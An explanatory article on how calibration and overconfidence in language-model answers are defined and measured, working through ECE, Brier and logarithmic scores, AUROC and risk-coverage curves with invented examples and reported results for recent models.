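# Measuring Calibrated Uncertainty and Overconfidence in AI-Generated Text

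## What does it mean for a text to be overconfident?

A text is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its record of being right supports. Researchers first learned to measure this mismatch in weather forecasts and human judgement, and they now apply the same ideas to text written by language models, which are programs that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to look up facts and get advice. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong answers are often written in the same fluent, assured prose as the right ones.

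Two models each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a pair of drugs interacts dangerously. They give identical answers, 90 of which are right. The first model adds "I'm not sure about this one" to 20 of its answers, and 8 of its 10 errors are among those 20. The second writes all 100 answers in the same tone. A pharmacist who has time to check only 20 answers can catch 8 of the first model's errors by checking the 20 it was unsure about. With the second model, the pharmacist has to pick 20 answers at random and will catch 2 errors on average.

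The usual measures miss this difference because they compare only the model's answers with the answer key and ignore whatever it wrote about its certainty. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, 90 of 100. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, 45 of 50, and recall is the share of the real interactions that the model finds, also 45 of 50. All three are 90% for both models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue from a similar pair of models that developers should publish a second figure alongside accuracy. They looked through the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of test results but no such figure. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

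### The basic terms

Confidence means how likely an answer is to be correct, as a model's probabilities, stated numbers, wording or behaviour signal it. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

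When a source gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The source is overconfident if only 70 are right and underconfident if 95 are. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) used these figures for human judges. Over a whole set of answers, overconfidence is the mean confidence minus the share of answers that are correct.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. Psychologists often call it sensitivity, as Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, do. A model can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model put a percentage on each of the 100 drug answers in one of these four ways:

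| Confidence in the 100 answers | Mean confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Does it single out the doubtful answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% on 80 answers, 60% on the doubtful 20 | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| 90% on every answer | 90% | 0 | No |
| 99% on every answer | 99% | +9 points | No |
| 70% on 80 answers, 50% on the doubtful 20 | 66% | −24 points | Yes |

A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the pharmacist find the 20 doubtful answers. A model that assigns 70% to the sound answers and 50% to the doubtful ones is badly underconfident, yet it identifies the same 20 answers as the model in the top row. A gap of zero between average confidence and accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. A model that assigns 87.5% to the 80 sound answers and 100% to the 20 doubtful ones would also average 90%, but it would be most confident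 on the answers it most often gets wrong.

These definitions apply to sets of answers, so it is awkward to call a single sentence overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that one false statement made with 70% confidence doesn't show that a person is overconfident, but 10,000 such statements of which only 25 were true would be strong evidence. To show that a sentence is overconfident, an evaluator has to collect many others that sound equally sure and count how many are true. The exception is a claim of complete certainty, which a single error is enough to refute.

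### Where confidence can be read

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. Longer answers are harder to assess because, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, token probabilities measure uncertainty about a string of words, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. If a model puts 40% on "Paris", 30% on "It is Paris" and 25% on "The capital is Paris", it puts 95% on the claim but only 40% on its most likely wording. One way around this is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers make the same claim.

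The model can also give a number, such as "80%", usually because someone asked for one. This is called stated confidence, or verbalized confidence in many papers. The number looks more exact than it is. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that models favour multiples of five, much as people do when they give a rough figure.

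A text can also be overconfident in its wording. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", and a strengthener, such as "I am certain that", does the opposite. Hedges are imperfect evidence of low confidence because people also use them for other reasons. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) explains that "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" can simply be polite. Leaving out hedges also conveys confidence, so an error can mislead readers simply because it is unhedged. The paper cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots a snippet of a news article and asked for details such as its headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses.

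In the same test ChatGPT never abstained, meaning that it never declined to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Abstention is the plainest case of confidence showing in behaviour, and there is good evidence that it can reflect something inside the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured the confidence of four models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second roughly ten times as strongly as the rival explanations they tested, such as the subject matter of the question. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, they also pushed its internal activity towards the pattern typical of high-confidence answers, which made it abstain less, while the opposite push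 made it abstain more.

Abstention is still a coarse signal. It shows only that a model's confidence fell below some threshold, which varies with the model and its instructions. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. That low rate does not show that the model had good reason to be sure of its answers to the other 96%.

A reader can see the number, the wording and the behaviour because all three are in the text. Chat windows do not normally display token probabilities. Some companies provide them to programmers on request, but many do not. Programs that act on a model's output also usually receive only the text.

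A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the signal, because calibration can differ from one signal to another. Terranova and colleagues compared the signals in 23 openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten repeated answers, hedges (which the researchers converted to probabilities using human ratings), and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options and let some of the models write freely, token probabilities were worse calibrated than hedges. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for hedges, both very large on a scale where 0 is perfect. The models were small by commercial standards, at 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may not hold for the leading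 systems.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

An answer can be uncertain because the model lacks a fact (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has more than one right answer (aleatoric uncertainty). *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) illustrates the second kind with the question "Who played Annie?" Aileen Quinn played her in the 1982 film of the musical, Alicia Morton in the 1999 version and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 version. A model may have all three casts in its training data and still be unable to give one correct name. It should instead ask which version the user means or list all three actresses with their years.

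Now suppose the user asks specifically about the 1999 film, and the model has little information about the cast. It should reply "I think it was Alicia Morton, but I'm not certain" or "I don't know". Wording that suits uncertainty about the facts does not suit uncertainty about the question, or vice versa. For example, answering the vague question with "Probably Aileen Quinn" suggests doubt about the casting, when the only doubt is about what the user means.

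A percentage doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge, and neither does repeated sampling. A model can have the knowledge and still produce several different valid answers, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes, so disagreement between samples may come from either source. Standard calibration measures treat both alike. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention where the input is ambiguous, and looking things up or further training where knowledge is missing. Abstention seems too blunt for a conversation. They call ambiguity irreducible, which is true of a fixed test question, but a user can usually remove it with one more sentence.

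The two kinds also mix, because a model's ignorance can hide a question's ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) separates the ambiguity in the question from the part of it that a given model can detect. If a question fits two films and a model has information about only one, the model's answers will agree with each other and its confidence will look high.

Even when models can detect ambiguity, they seldom mention it. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised the ambiguous questions, often 60–80% of the time, when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. But when simply asked to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the models that most often asked what the user meant did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The recognition rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because many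 of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. The models were also old by late 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest).

### Where the measurements came from

Forecasters faced the problem first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to predict whatever would score well instead of what they expected. He called this "hedging", almost the opposite of the word's present sense. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be penalised by the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which makes giving an honest estimate the best policy. He wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat this system by claiming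 certainty without the skill to justify it.

In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people, in most tasks, overestimated how much they knew. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters, who had given probabilities daily for years, were well calibrated on questions such as whether it would rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest practice as the reason but do not claim to have shown it. Steyvers and Peters report a comparison in which people and language models did the same task, and both tended to be overconfident.

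Guo and colleagues brought the subject into modern machine learning in 2017. They compared a 5-layer image-recognition network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training improves its score by raising its confidence, though they don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

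All of that work concerned probabilities that a person or program gave as numbers. Lin and colleagues asked whether a language model could learn to write its confidence as part of its text. They measured how often GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was right on each type of addition and subtraction problem. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and its success rate on that type of problem, such as "61%". The answers stayed fixed, so training could improve only the confidence.

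They tested the trained model on two unfamiliar kinds of question, and its stated percentages beat the alternatives on only one. On questions with many right answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), the stated percentages had a mean squared error of 22.0, on a scale where lower is better and 100 is the worst possible. Token probabilities scored 37.4, and a single fixed percentage for every answer scored 34.1. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 15.5, no better than the fixed percentage (15.3) and worse than token probabilities (10.4). The model was also underconfident on the questions with many answers. Those questions were easier than its training problems, which GPT-3 mostly got wrong.

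In another version, the model used words instead of numbers. Labels from "lowest" to "highest" worked, but arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better, which suggests that the model relied little on the words' ordinary meanings. Lin and colleagues also considered whether the model had merely learned that sums with big numbers are harder. A simple statistical model built on such cues did worse on both tests. They took this, along with other evidence, as a tentative sign that GPT-3 was using information about its own answers that it already had before the training. They wanted that result because they saw calibration as only part of honesty, since a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person and giving percentages unrelated to its own internal state.

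## How is a stated probability scored?

To score a stated probability, an evaluator needs the confidence the model gave for each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was right. In the formulas below, *c* is the confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three invented models show how the common measures differ. They answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right.

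| Model | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 |
| B | 90% on six, 40% on four | 6 of the 6, and 1 of the 4 |
| C | 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 |

Model B is the most useful of the three, because anyone who rechecks the four answers it rated 40% likely to be correct will find all three errors. Model A's stated probability is right on average but is the same for every answer. Model C is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A measure should rank B first, but the most popular measure of calibration ranks A first.

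### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is a graph of accuracy against confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces reliability diagrams to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. Brier published such a table in 1950 for 85 rain forecasts, and it rained on only half the occasions when the forecast probability was 80% or more.

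Model B's diagram has two points. The point at 40% confidence is below the diagonal because only 25% of those answers are right, so B is overconfident there. The point at 90% is above the diagonal because all six answers are right, so B is underconfident there. A diagram is the best way to see this sort of pattern, but it gives no single figure for comparing models. A point based on four answers also looks as reliable as one based on four thousand unless the evaluator plots the counts too.

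The simplest single figure is the signed gap, which is the overconfidence of the whole set:

signed gap = mean of (*c* − *y*)

The signed gap is +0.25 for model C and 0 for model A. It is also 0 for model B, because six of its stated probabilities are 10 points too low and the other four are 15 points too high, which cancel out. The signed gap therefore shows only whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low on average.

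Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling by ignoring the sign within each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Model B has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Model C has an ECE of 0.25, and model A has a perfect ECE of 0. Any model can match A's ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

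A low ECE still helps a person who acts on the stated probabilities. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals any error, and that an uncaught error wastes five minutes. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above one in five, so a user who trusts the percentages will check every answer below 80%. With model A, the user checks all ten answers and spends 10 minutes. With model C, the user checks nothing, misses three errors and loses 15 minutes. With model B, the user checks four answers and spends 4 minutes. The user loses five more minutes with C than with A because C is miscalibrated, and six fewer with B than with A because B singles out the doubtful answers.

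*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) presents a general result for decisions whose payoffs run from 0 to 1. A person who takes a model's probabilities at face value loses on average at most twice the ECE, compared with the best possible use of the same probabilities. Model A's ECE is zero, so taking its percentages at face value is the best way to use them, although they are still of little use.

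The bound also applies only to the whole set of answers. A model might give 80% to every answer and be right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of medical ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0, though the model is overconfident by 15 points on the medical questions, where errors matter more. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each of many chosen subgroups as well as overall.

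### How the bins change the result

ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. If all ten of model B's answers go into one bin, its ECE is 0, because its mean confidence equals its accuracy. With separate bins for the 90% and 40% answers, its ECE is 0.12. If B's confidences varied by a fraction of a percentage point from answer to answer, and each answer fell in its own narrow bin, the accuracy in every bin would be 0 or 1 and the ECE would be about 0.24.

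Gopalan and Hu give a starker example with two questions, one that a model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. If the model gives 50% to both answers, its ECE is 0. If it gives 50.1% to the right answer and 49.9% to the wrong one, the ECE without bins rises to 0.499, even though the probabilities have barely changed and are, if anything, better. Binning does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on the number of bins. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 50%, which separates the two answers and keeps the ECE near 0.5. With eleven, both answers fall in the middle bin and the ECE returns to 0.

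Models tend to state round percentages, and bin boundaries usually fall on round numbers too. With ten equal bins, whether an answer at exactly 90% is grouped with those at 85% or those at 95% depends on a convention in the software. An evaluator with plenty of answers can avoid this by grouping them by exact percentage.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a moving average. Their measure, SmoothECE, spreads each answer's error over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped weight *K*, so that answers at 49.9% and 50.1% count as neighbours:

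SmoothECE = ∫ |mean of *K*(*t*, *c*) × (*y* − *c*)| d*t*, for *t* from 0 to 1

The width of the bell matters as much as the width of a bin would, but the evaluator doesn't choose it. A computer finds the width that equals the SmoothECE it produces. In an example plotted in the SmoothECE paper, ordinary ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and SmoothECE is 0.138. Readers have to check which smoothed measure a paper used, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another "smooth ECE" with a fixed width of 0.01, and a separate "smooth calibration error".

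The practical effect of the bins is less clear. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram et al. (2024) compared binned ECE with their own smoothed version on image classifiers, and the two stayed close. They call these experiments initial. Image classifiers produce finely graded probabilities, so the result may not carry over to language models that mostly answer "90%" or "95%".

Smoothing does not solve the larger problem, since model A's SmoothECE is still 0 and model B's is still about 0.12. According to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), the smoothed diagram also does not show sharpness, which is how far a model's probabilities move away from the average. That made it hard to choose between two methods of correcting a model's confidence.

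### The Brier score, and why it is proper

The Brier score is the squared penalty that Brier proposed for weather forecasts, averaged over all the answers:

Brier score = mean of (*c* − *y*)²

A lower score is better. Model A's seven right answers each score 0.3² = 0.09 and its three wrong ones each score 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Model B scores 0.09 and model C about 0.27, so the most useful model now comes first. Brier made the same comparison with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasters scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. His scale runs to 2 because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so these scores correspond to 0.095 and 0.21 today.

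The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster who reports its true belief can expect to do at least as well as with any other report, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose the model's chance of being right is *p* and it reports *q*. With probability *p* the penalty is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is *q*², so

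expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not contain *q*, so the report does not affect it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when the report is honest and positive otherwise. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. It would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 100% for everything to which it assigned a probability above 50%.

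ECE fails the test for a different reason. Suppose a model has exactly a 90% chance of being right on six questions and a 40% chance on four, and reports those probabilities. In any ten answers, luck will move the share correct in each group away from 90% and 40%, and ECE counts every such departure as miscalibration. The model's ECE will average about 0.15. If it instead reports 70% for all ten questions, luck in one group can offset luck in the other, and its ECE will average only about 0.09. With thousands of answers both averages shrink towards zero, so the accurate reports can at best tie with the uniform 70%. The Brier score averages 0.15 for the accurate reports and 0.21 for the uniform 70%.

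Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing a set of probabilities with their average never makes the ECE worse, whatever the outcomes and however many forecasts there are. For example, replacing model B's ten probabilities with their average of 70% gives model A. The same holds for smoothed measures and every other calibration measure they knew of. In their most extreme case, the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster that honestly reports these probabilities has an ECE of at least one third without bins, however many forecasts it makes, while one that always reports 50% has an ECE close to zero.

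A forecaster who sees each result before making the next forecast can also improve its calibration score by misreporting what it believes. Suppose it gives 50% to ten coin tosses and six come up heads. If it then gives 50% to two events that it knows will not happen, its record at 50% becomes six out of twelve, which matches the forecast exactly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a strategy of this kind that brings ECE to 0. It also proves that when results arrive one at a time, no adequate calibration measure can fully remove the incentive to misreport, though some nearly do.

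Most tests of language models collect all the answers before scoring them, and for that setting Hartline and colleagues found a calibration measure that does reward honesty. It splits the answers into two bins at a random confidence level. In each bin it adds up *c* − *y* and squares the total, then adds the two squares and divides by the square of the number of answers. The score is the average of this result over all possible positions of the split. Model A scores 0, model B 0.0036 and model C 0.0625. A still ranks ahead of B, as it should, because the measure removes the incentive to misreport but still measures only calibration, not usefulness.

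*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that, when there are more than two possible answers, applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to the confidence in the chosen answer no longer guarantees truthfulness. This limit on the repair matters for language models, which usually choose an answer and then state a probability for it.

A company that trains a model to lower its ECE, or picks the version with the lowest ECE, is selecting for uninformative percentages that vary little between questions. The practical danger is in this development stage, since there is little reason to suspect a chatbot of manipulating its ECE during a test.

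### Splitting the Brier score

A single Brier score mixes several qualities. Meteorologists separate them with a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Let *a* be the share correct among answers given at the same confidence, and *m* the share correct overall:

Brier score = mean of (*c* − *a*)² − mean of (*a* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The term (*c* − *a*)² measures miscalibration. Forecasters call it reliability, which is confusing because a low value is good. The term (*a* − *m*)², called resolution, measures discrimination and is large when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. The remaining term, *m*(1 − *m*), depends only on how many answers were right.

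| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Set by accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

Model B's imperfect percentages add 0.015 to its score, but separating its answers lowers the score by nine times as much. The split also shows what an engineer could fix, because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction can always improve reliability but can't improve resolution. Replacing model B's 90% with 100% and its 40% with 25% would lower its score to 0.075. Replacing model C's 95% with 70% would lower its score to 0.21 and make it the same as model A, which no further correction would improve. An engineer would need far more than ten answers to make such a correction, since six right out of six is poor evidence for 100%.

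*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that splitting the Brier score into components reintroduces the problems of binning. The formula needs groups of answers with the same stated confidence, so evaluators often have to round the confidences first, and the estimates of the components are biased.

A different weakness of the overall score is that it depends strongly on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives 95% to everything scores 0.0475, which beats model B even though the 95% model's confidence doesn't help find its errors. A model that is often wrong can also score well. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score instead of ECE because it needs no bins, and compares models with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always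 reporting 25%. Model A, which is right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated, would do worse than this baseline. The guesser scores well because it is usually wrong and reports low confidence. A model that deliberately gave ten wrong answers and put 0% on each would get a perfect score of 0. Accuracy therefore has to be reported with the Brier score, and comparisons are safest between models that answered the same questions.

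A skill score adjusts for accuracy by comparing a model with a simple reference. If the reference always reports the overall accuracy, *m*, the Brier skill score is 1 − (Brier score ÷ [*m*(1 − *m*)]). Model A scores 0, model B 0.57 and model C −0.30. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, although Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

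### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It depends on the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = mean of −ln *c* for right answers and −ln(1 − *c*) for wrong ones

With this sign, a lower score is better. Model A scores 0.61, model B 0.31 and model C 0.93, so the order is the same as for the Brier score. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%. If model C had given 100% to every answer, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.27 to 0.30, while its logarithmic score would have become infinite.

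The logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence suits settings in which false certainty could be disastrous. It is a nuisance with language models that freely write "100%", because one such error outweighs everything else in the test. Evaluators can cap the confidence, but the choice of cap then affects the result. A wrong answer at 100% receives a penalty of 4.6 if the cap is 99% and 6.9 if it is 99.9%.

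Two proper rules can also rank the same models differently. Suppose two models each get nine of ten questions right, one stating 99.9% confidence every time and the other 65%. The first has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.15) but the worse logarithmic score (0.69 against 0.49). Both rules reward honest probabilities, so the choice between them depends on how heavily to penalize a rare but very confident error.

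### AUROC and the cost of withholding answers

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name from radar engineering, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

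AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Each model in the example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For models A and C every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5. For model B, the six right answers at 90% have higher confidence than all three wrong ones, which gives 18 points, and the right answer at 40% ties with all three, which adds 1.5. Model B therefore scores 19.5 ÷ 21, or about 0.93.

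The rule for ties matters when models give round numbers. If ties counted as zero, model B would drop to 0.86 and model A to 0. A published AUROC for stated percentages is hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains how they counted ties.

AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. If model B halved its percentages to 45% and 20%, its AUROC would not change, though it would be underconfident by 35 points. AUROC therefore doesn't measure whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It also doesn't show what a user would have to give up to avoid errors, which requires a curve.

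To draw the curve, the evaluator withholds answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records how many right and wrong answers remain at each step. With model B, withholding the four answers at 40% removes all three errors and one of the seven right answers. The answers from models A and C can't be ordered by confidence, so withholding some removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in a single number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes it as the average error when answers are kept in order of confidence. It is 0.30 for models A and C and about 0.08 for model B.

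Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use such a curve to argue that even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share would fall to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. Most published AUROCs they reviewed for factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85, though several of those came from GPT-4 and models of similar age.

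Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers without using a language model, drawing the confidence in each from one of two overlapping beta distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong. They chose the distributions to resemble confidence patterns from an earlier experiment on real models, then adjusted the confidence values to make them calibrated, so that weak discrimination would be the only obstacle. They also assumed that the model answers or withholds based on a single confidence cut-off, and that a withheld answer is neither an error nor useful.

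The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model declined. At that point the model answers about 41% of the questions, 36% correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers a user receives are still wrong. Reducing that share to 5% would require the model to withhold about 97% of its correct answers, based on the same curves. The confidence signal is still useful, because a model that withheld answers at random would have to withhold 80% of its correct answers, rather than 52%, to limit wrong answers to 5% of all questions.

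The share of correct answers lost also depends on the shape of the two curves, which AUROC does not capture. A signal that identifies 42% of the wrong answers with certainty and is useless for the rest also has an AUROC of 0.71, but reaching the 5% target with it would mean losing 66% of the correct answers. A signal that instead identifies 42% of the correct answers with certainty would have the same AUROC and lose 46%. The 52% figure therefore illustrates how large the loss can be, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the loss for every signal with an AUROC of 0.71.

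For this reason, Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve instead of ECE or AUROC. The curve also shows when a developer has reduced errors only by making a model decline more questions, a common kind of false progress that moves the model along the same curve. A real improvement means more correct answers at the same error rate. How heavily a test should penalise wrong answers compared with "I don't know" is a separate choice.

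### Which measure answers which question

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Yona and colleagues would put discrimination first, because only discrimination lets a system separate its errors from its correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. The disagreement is partly about who uses the confidence. An engineer with a few thousand marked answers can correct poor calibration and choose a cut-off, so weak discrimination is the harder problem. A person who reads "90%" in a chat window can do neither, and needs answers given at 90% to be right about 90% of the time.

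| Practical question | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model too sure of itself overall? | Signed gap | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Can a reader take its percentages at face value? | ECE or SmoothECE | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| At which confidence levels is it wrong about itself? | Reliability diagram | On the diagonal | Below it at 40%, above it at 90% | Below it at 95% |
| Which model gives better probabilities on the same questions? | Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
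| Which does so if one very confident error could be disastrous? | Logarithmic score | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Does confidence tend to be higher on right answers? | AUROC | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| How many right answers must go to remove every error? | Curve of errors against answers withheld | All 7 | 1 of 7 | All 7 |

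## How overconfident are current models when asked for a number?

The answer varies widely, even within one family of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and researchers have compared its stated confidence, or that of the related Sol Ultra, with its results on three very different tasks:

| Task | Model | Mean stated confidence | Share right or solved | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
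| Telling photographs of people from AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 92.8% | +0.1 points |
| Answering 123 questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 points |
| Resolving 87 open mathematical conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 points |

The portrait figures come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the question-answering figures from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), and the conjecture figures from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The success rate was more than 80 points lower on the conjectures than on the portraits, but confidence was only 31 points lower. Much of the difference in overconfidence therefore comes from task difficulty.

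### Overconfidence on average

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. The sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, reading comprehension from the SAT, judging supplied answers (half of them deliberately false), and life expectancy. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each option, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the answer. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points on average.

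That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and on the ready-made answers. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. A test with more science questions and fewer logic puzzles would have produced a smaller figure from the same models. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also old by late 2026.

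### Why harder tests produce more overconfidence

Psychologists documented this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people in the 1970s. It is difficult to study with ordinary questions, because a logic puzzle differs from a science question in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probability for any guess from US government life tables and compare the model's answer with that instead of with a single outcome.

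The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest version of the task, where the guess had to be within one year. Their mean confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest version, where the guess had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident by about 12 points, with a mean confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

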